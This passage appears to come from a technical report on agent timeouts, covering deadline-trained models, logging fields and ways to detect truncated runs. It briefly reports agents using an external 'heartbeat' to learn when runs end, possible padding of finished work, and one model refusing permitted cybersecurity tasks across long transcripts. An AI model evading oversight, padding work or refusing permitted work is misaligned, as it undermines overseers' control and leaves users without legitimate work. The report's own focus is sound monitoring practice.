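| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (reasoning) | 92.0 | 62.9 | 68.2 |

Answering first helped the two ordinary Qwen models most, since they already had a draft answer when they reached the limit. The DeepSeek model reasoned first regardless of the prompt, so it often had no draft by then. On harder problems, QwQ's accuracy fell from 87.6% with 8,192 tokens to 35.6% with 200.

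A forced answer can also mislead an analyst more than a missing one, because it looks like any other answer, whereas a response that breaks off is visibly incomplete. QwQ's forced answers were wrong more than half the time at 150 tokens. The harness should therefore label forced answers as forced.

These models are old, and 150 tokens is a very tight limit for a reasoning model, so the size of the loss may not carry over to current agents. The benefit of an early draft probably does, in some form. An agent can write a provisional report after its first few steps and update it as it works, listing both what it has found and what it has not yet examined, so that a record remains if the run ends suddenly.

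### Training a model to meet a deadline

Developers can also train a model to manage its time, as the Frogger experiments did with moving traffic. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions within a time budget, using a tool that reports the elapsed time. A larger model first produced a million example solutions under different budgets. After learning from these, along with examples of games and data analysis, the smaller model practiced with this reward:

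- 0 if it finished late;
- a small fixed reward if it finished on time with a wrong answer;
- the fixed reward, a reward for correctness and a bonus for using the available time if it finished on time with a right answer.

The bonus was proportional to sin(π*t* / 2*T*), where *t* is the time used and *T* is the limit. A correct answer at half the limit earned 71% of the maximum bonus, and one at 90% earned 99%, so the model had a reason to use much of its time but little reason to risk the last few seconds. During training, the researchers also scaled the reported generation time to imitate slower and faster computers, so that the model would have to rely on the clock instead of learning one fixed speed.

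In the test, each model had 75% of the time it had taken without a limit. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. TimelyLM-8B is the trained version of Qwen3-8B.

| Model | AIME on time (correct) | GPQA on time (correct) | MATH on time (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% (33.3%) | 43.4% (33.3%) | 75.0% (74.0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% (30.0%) | 48.0% (44.0%) | 34.0% (34.0%) |
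| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% (26.7%) | 36.0% (20.0%) | 48.0% (42.0%) |
| TimelyLM-8B | 53.3% (33.3%) | 52.0% (36.0%) | 56.0% (52.0%) |

DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer at least once on every question but was late on two-thirds of the AIME problems. Checking the time helps only if the model then changes what it does. TimelyLM's reasoning grew much longer as the budget increased, while the untrained Qwen models' reasoning grew only slightly longer.

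The untrained models' on-time rates should also be read with some caution. Running times vary, so a model that ignores the limit will sometimes finish within 75% of its earlier time anyway. The improvement from training is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

Finishing more problems on time didn't always lead to many more correct answers. On AIME, training raised the on-time rate by 23 percentage points but the share of correct answers by only about 7. If the set had the usual 30 problems, the model finished about seven more on time and got about two more right. On MATH, which has easier problems, the share of correct answers rose by 10 points.

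Most of the gain in on-time rate came from the example solutions, which raised it on AIME from 30% to 46.7%. The practice with rewards added another 6.6 points on AIME and nothing on MATH. Ordinary reward training without a time limit, applied after the examples, reduced the on-time rate on all three sets.

The bonus for using more time could unintentionally reward a model for stretching out work it has already finished. Ma and colleagues do not report such padding, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found something similar in Astra's sleeping runs. They could only suggest that training on duration instructions might explain why some agents keep time better than others.

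### Who should keep the time?

A time limit enforced by the harness works even if the model doesn't keep to it. Even after training, TimelyLM missed 44% to 48% of its shortened deadlines. In *AgentTime*, 41 of the 1,991 runs continued until a hidden cutoff at twice the task's longest requested duration. But it's hard to build a harness that can identify which remaining step matters most. An agent with a good sense of time could skip the less important pages and finish the one with the login form.

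Giving agents more control over time may also create a safety risk. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko caution that sleeping or stopping early is not itself evidence that an agent is trying to avoid oversight. Still, that possibility is a good reason to keep the official clock and the power to end a run outside the agent's control.

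In the 10-minute example, the developer could tell the agent that it has 450 seconds for the investigation, cancel unfinished work at 500 seconds, and end the whole run at 600. An agent that keeps to its budget will choose what to leave out. If it is still working at 500 seconds, it will lose its last step, but the harness will still have 100 seconds to produce and save a report.

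## What must be logged to make a timeout visible?

To recognize a timeout, an analyst needs to know which limit expired, when it expired, and what the agent was doing. The harness has this information when it stops the agent, but it helps the analyst only if the harness saves it and the final report includes it.

### The record

| Part of the run | What to record | What an analyst can learn |
|---|---|---|
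| Each model call | Times of the request, first token and last token; output tokens, including reasoning; token cap; time limit; stop reason; attempt number | Whether a queue or long reasoning made the call slow, and whether a limit cut it off |
| Each tool call | Start and end times; time limit; exit state | Whether the tool found nothing or didn't finish |
| The whole run | All limits; the limit that ended the run; last completed action; planned checks not reached | Which conclusions the run can support |

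The exit state of a tool call needs more values than "succeeded" and "failed", which don't cover a command that the harness moved to the background or a payment request whose reply never came. Five values cover most cases: completed, returned an error, timed out and stopped, timed out but still running, and unknown.

The harness should log every attempt at a call separately. In the earlier retry example, three attempts timed out over 194 seconds before a fourth succeeded. A log that kept only the successful attempt would show a fast call after an unexplained gap of more than three minutes.

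The harness should write a log entry when each call starts as well as when it ends. Tracing software often sends the record of an operation only after the operation has finished, so if the harness crashes during a call, the record of that call can be lost.

Even a completed tool call may return nothing useful. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the model Qwen3-30B-A3B on a set of web-search tasks in *UniACE*. It scored 24.5% with live web access and 59.0% with saved copies of the reference pages. In the live runs they examined, some pages had become unavailable, and some sites blocked automated visitors by returning empty or garbled text. The saved copies also changed what evidence the model could find and how it was presented, so failed retrieval may explain only part of the gap. Logging the amount of text each page returned lets an analyst distinguish an empty page from one that had text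 but not the answer.

### A log of the phishing session

This invented log records the slow phishing session from the earlier example. The harness stops the agent at 60 seconds, and the password form would have appeared after the fourth step. Times are in seconds from the start. Each tool call had a 20-second limit, and none needed a retry.

| Step | Request | First token | Last token | Output tokens | Stop reason | Tool call | Tool start and end | Exit state |
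|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 410 | Tool request | Open the page | 9.0–14.0 | Completed |
| 2 | 14.0 | 14.8 | 41.0 | 1,310 | Tool request | Close the cookie notice | 41.0–46.0 | Completed |
| 3 | 46.0 | 46.8 | 55.0 | 410 | Tool request | Click "View document" | 55.0–60.0 | Completed |

The harness then adds a record for the whole run:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Ended by | Session time limit, 60 s |
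| Last completed action | Step 3, click "View document" |
| Planned checks not reached | Continue to the sign-in page; look for a credential form |

Every call in the first table succeeded, so an analyst searching it for errors would find none. The system might report "no credential form observed" from those entries alone. If it also has the run record, it can report "form stage not reached: the session hit its 60-second limit after step 3". It should also withhold a "Safe" verdict, because it never completed a check that the verdict depends on.

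Analysts can also use the log to find the cause of a delay. Long reasoning caused the delay in step 2. The model call took 27 seconds, but its first token arrived after 0.8 seconds, and the model then wrote about three times as much as in the other steps. If the first token had taken 18.8 seconds and the model had written only 410 tokens, the likely cause would have been a queue at the provider. A faster server would help in both cases, but asking the model to reason less would help only in the first.

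A harness can list only the checks that somebody planned. An agent can't plan the exact steps to a form on an unfamiliar website, so the plan has to use general stages, such as loading the page, following its main link and looking for a form. A truncated run also needs a general warning, since with more time the agent might have found something that no stage anticipated.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

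OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists standard names for generative AI data, including names for most of these fields. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the data software records about its own operation. Its basic record is a span, which covers one operation and has a start and end time.

| Information needed | What the conventions offer |
|---|---|
| Start and end of a call | The times of the span |
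| Time of the first token | Time to the first piece of a streamed response |
| Amount of text | Output tokens, with reasoning tokens also counted separately |
| Token cap | Maximum tokens requested |
| Stop reason | Finish reasons, such as "stop" or "length" |
| Tool call | Its name, identifier, arguments and result |
| Time limit of a call or run | No specific field |
| Number of retries | No specific field |
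| Limit that ended the run | No specific field |
| Planned checks not reached | No specific field |

The conventions therefore cover token caps better than time limits. A response that hits its token cap has a finish reason. If the harness stops waiting before the response is complete, there may be no finish reason, and the analyst has to look for an error instead.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* lets developers record an error as the provider's or client library's error code, the name of the exception, or another identifier from a small set. Two harnesses can follow this rule and still label the same timeout differently, much as the Bigtable database service uses two status codes for an overrun deadline. A search for timeouts therefore has to include every label in use.

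Missing data can also be ambiguous. The field for a tool's result is used only if the tool succeeded, so an empty field may mean that the tool failed or that it had nothing to return. Developers may also omit or shorten messages, which often contain sensitive information, so a message that breaks off in the log may have been complete when the agent wrote it.

OpenTelemetry now keeps these conventions in a separate repository, according to *Moved*, a notice on the old page. Newer versions there may fill some of the gaps. In the meantime, developers can add their own fields for the time limit, the attempt number and the reason a run ended.

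### Finding timeouts afterwards

In logs without these fields, an analyst has to infer which runs timed out. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, wrote a rubric for this as part of a study of why agents fail difficult tasks. A run matches "Agent Timeout" if it shows any of these signs:

- An error message or exception mentions a timeout.
- A field for the reason the run ended indicates a timeout or cutoff.
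- The run time is within about 5% of the limit.
- The final message announces an action, such as "next I'll...", that the agent never carried out.

The rubric excludes runs where the agent finished by itself and runs where the scoring program, rather than the agent, ran out of time. It allows a run to have both a timeout and another failure. If an agent writes a wrong answer and then times out while checking it, the run gets both labels. If reviewers had to choose one, they would leave either the timeout or the wrong answer unrecorded.

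The last two signs can mislead. A run that finishes on its own after 58 minutes of a 60-minute limit still matches the run-time sign. Such runs are more likely when the limit is tight. In Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks that Shi and colleagues built from many benchmarks, the limit is typically 1.2 times the run time of the fastest leading model. If that model takes 50 minutes, the limit is 60, and a model that takes 14% to 20% longer will finish on its own within 5% of the limit.

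A run can also end just after the agent announces an action, even with time left. Shi and colleagues describe cases in which a harness treated the end of the model's message as the end of the task. The agent wrote that it would create a file, and the harness closed the run before it could.

#### Do people and models agree on the labels?

Shi and colleagues had two groups of three people label 182 failed runs, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

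κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which two reviewers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Across all 18 failure types, the two groups reached 0.66. For timeouts, they passed the study's threshold of 0.5.

A language model that applied the same kind of labels agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.51 overall, but at best 0.48 for timeouts. If the model and the people each labeled 100 of 1,000 runs as timeouts, a kappa of 0.48 would mean that they agreed on about 91% of all runs but had only about 53 timeouts in common.

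When the researchers gave the model more forceful instructions, telling it to give timeouts priority over other labels, it never chose the timeout label and kappa fell to zero. They therefore combined timeouts with five other unreliable labels in a group called "Others", which applied to 17% to 24% of runs, depending on the agent, so their audit of about 6,000 failures gives no separate rate for timeouts. The audit also left out 1.6% of runs, mostly because their transcripts were too long for the labeling model, and timeouts may be more common among long transcripts.

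The harness applies the limits, so it can record in one field which limit ended the run. That field would be more reliable than a model's reading of thousands of words of transcript. Human or model reviewers could then concentrate on why the agent needed so long.

#### One event, two names

Even accurate labels can be hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues sort failures into two groups:

| Group | Categories |
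|---|---|
| Decisions | Parsing failure, tool invocation error, reasoning deficit |
| Execution | Iteration limit exceeded, context overflow, timeout |

A context overflow occurs when the conversation is longer than the amount of text the model can process. An iteration is one step, and the agents could take at most 20.

Timeouts made up less than 5% of failures for each of the four models in this analysis, but 32.4% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 24.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's came from hitting the iteration limit. Shi and colleagues' rubric also counts a run that uses up its steps as an "Agent Timeout". An analyst comparing the two studies' timeout figures could conclude that GPT-5-mini rarely ran out of steps, when about a third of its failures ended that way.

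Zhu and colleagues also appear to give each failure a single category. For GPT-5-mini, the three largest categories add up to 94.5%, which leaves 5.5% for the other three. If each failure does have only one category, readers can't tell from the figures how many of the runs that reached a limit had also gone wrong in another way.

Limits ended far more runs on Harbor-Index than in *UniACE*. Shi and colleagues sorted 1,259 failures there into 453 timeouts without an answer (36%), near misses, and answers that were far off. Some of the other failed runs may also have timed out after producing an answer. Harbor-Index has harder tasks and tighter time limits than many benchmarks, so this contrast is weak evidence that the agents themselves differ.

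### What scores hide

Analysts can know which limit ended a run without knowing what the agent did before then. The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the correct solution, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens, so a run could exhaust a budget without any time limit.

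About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals to do the task. The model typically entered these refusals through the tool for submitting solutions, which it called 60,000 times across 710 attempts. An analyst who saw only the length of the transcripts might mistake them for persistent attempts at hard problems. The pass rate counted the long transcripts as failures, but they were no evidence of whether the model could solve the tasks.

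Three other models sometimes stopped working after an initial attempt. They claimed the task was impossible, asked the user for help or summarized their progress, and the harness kept prompting them to continue. Such a run can reach its token limit long after the agent has given up. The log entry "ended by token limit" would be accurate, but an analyst would also need to see the agent's last useful action to avoid concluding that a larger budget would have helped.

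The researchers found these problems by first reading a sample of transcripts, then plotting the lengths and types of messages, and then searching for particular phrases and having another model label messages. The refusals stood out in the plot of transcript lengths. A plot of run times can reveal timeouts in the same way. If a fifth of all runs end within a second of the 600-second mark, the limit probably ended most of them, even if the error fields don't record a timeout.

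Token counts also showed that two of the reasoning models hardly used any reasoning tokens, even though the institute had set reasoning effort to high. Someone studying timeouts could therefore be misled by comparing "high" and "low" effort without checking that the models reasoned for different lengths of time.

The institute used a model to label only some of the transcripts, showed it one message at a time, and assumed its labels were accurate. The institute's percentages for less clearly defined behavior, such as giving up, are therefore less certain than its counts of messages and tool calls.

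Sometimes the benchmark is at fault. Shi and colleagues reviewed four tasks that they had converted from Gaia2, the simulated-phone benchmark, for their own harness. The converted version never triggered the events that the scoring program was waiting for. One agent worked for 270 steps over 36 hours and received only empty notification lists. A timeout label on such a run would be correct, but no agent could have succeeded, even with more time.

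### Testing the whole pipeline with known delays

A team can test whether its reports reveal timeouts by deliberately causing some. For the phishing system, the test could use saved copies of pages that contain a form, so that the team knows the right answer and the pages don't change between runs. The harness first runs without an added delay, then replays the same model responses with a delay of known length at one point. In the run without the delay, the form appears at 56 seconds, four seconds before the timeout.

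| Delay added to step 2 | Form would appear at | Correct report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 s | Form found |
| 3 s | 59 s | Form found |
| 5 s | 61 s | Form stage not reached |
| 18 s | 74 s | Form stage not reached |

If the system reports "no form observed" in either of the last two cases, the delay has changed its conclusion without a warning. The three-second delay tests for the opposite fault, unnecessary warnings. A system that attached a timeout warning to every report would handle the longer delays correctly, but readers would soon learn to ignore the warning.

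Replaying the responses ensures that only the timing changes, but it can't show how an agent would react to having less time. To test that, the team needs live runs with and without the delay, and many of them, because live runs also vary for other reasons. Suppose the system finds the form on 48 of 50 pages without a delay and reports "no form observed" on the other 2. With a delay, it finds the form on 10 pages, reports "not reached" on 30 and reports "no form observed" on 10. The delay has then caused about eight more false reports of "no form observed", with no warning attached to them.

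The position of the delay matters as well as its length:

- **Before a tool acts:** the harness may stop the tool, and the report should state that the action didn't happen.
- **After a tool acts but before its reply arrives:** the report should give the outcome as unknown until the agent has checked it.
- **During the final report:** the harness should fall back on its report template.
- **In the scoring program:** the result should be an invalid test rather than a failure by the agent.

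For actions such as payments, the team should test against a simulated service and vary the timing. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, the strongest models created duplicates when requests took effect late, and a test that simulated only lost replies would have missed them.

### What a good log still can't show

Some providers hide the reasoning text, so a log may show that a model spent 27 seconds writing 1,310 tokens but not whether it was making progress or repeating itself. If the provider sends nothing until the reasoning ends, the time to the first visible token includes both queueing and reasoning. The token count can help separate them, but it often arrives only at the end of the response. A call that times out may therefore leave neither text nor a count, and in that case the log should record the cause of the delay as unknown.

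Clocks on different machines may also disagree. Suppose the remote service's clock is three seconds behind the harness's. If the harness gives up on a request at 60.0 seconds and the service finishes the work at 62.0, the service's log will show 59.0. It will then look as if the service finished in time and the reply was lost.

An analyst can estimate the difference from an earlier exchange. Let the harness send a request at *t*₁ and receive the reply at *t*₄ by its own clock, and let the service record the request's arrival at *t*₂ and its reply at *t*₃. The request can't arrive before the harness sends it, and the reply can't arrive before the service sends it. The service's clock is therefore ahead of the harness's by an amount *d* for which

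*t*₃ − *t*₄ ≤ *d* ≤ *t*₂ − *t*₁.

With *t*₁ = 10.0, *t*₂ = 7.2, *t*₃ = 7.3 and *t*₄ = 10.5, *d* lies between −3.2 and −2.8, so the service's clock is about three seconds behind. The method assumes the difference stays constant. For durations within the harness, it's simpler to use a timer that clock corrections don't affect. Agents that control a screen need especially consistent timestamps, because the cause of a miss can depend on whether the screen changed before or after the decision.

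Storage is usually a smaller problem for text. Shi and colleagues published compressed records of 793,698 runs that take up about 340 gigabytes, or roughly 430 kilobytes each. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a day would collect about 1.6 terabytes a year. But the researchers had first deleted some large temporary files and very large terminal recordings. Video of a browser session can also take up much more space. A company that can't keep everything could save the short run record for every run, and the full transcript and video for all truncated runs and a random sample of the others. Analysts need that sample to compare truncated runs with normal ones.

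Many readers will never open the log. A security manager may see only a verdict, or a chart that counts pages by verdict, so the report has to show "not reached" where the finding would otherwise go. TraceScope, for example, has three result values, and none of them means "not reached". The reporting software should copy the status from the run record, because a model summarizing a long log may omit it. Charts should count "not reached" separately from "not observed", and a page missing an essential check should go back into the queue.
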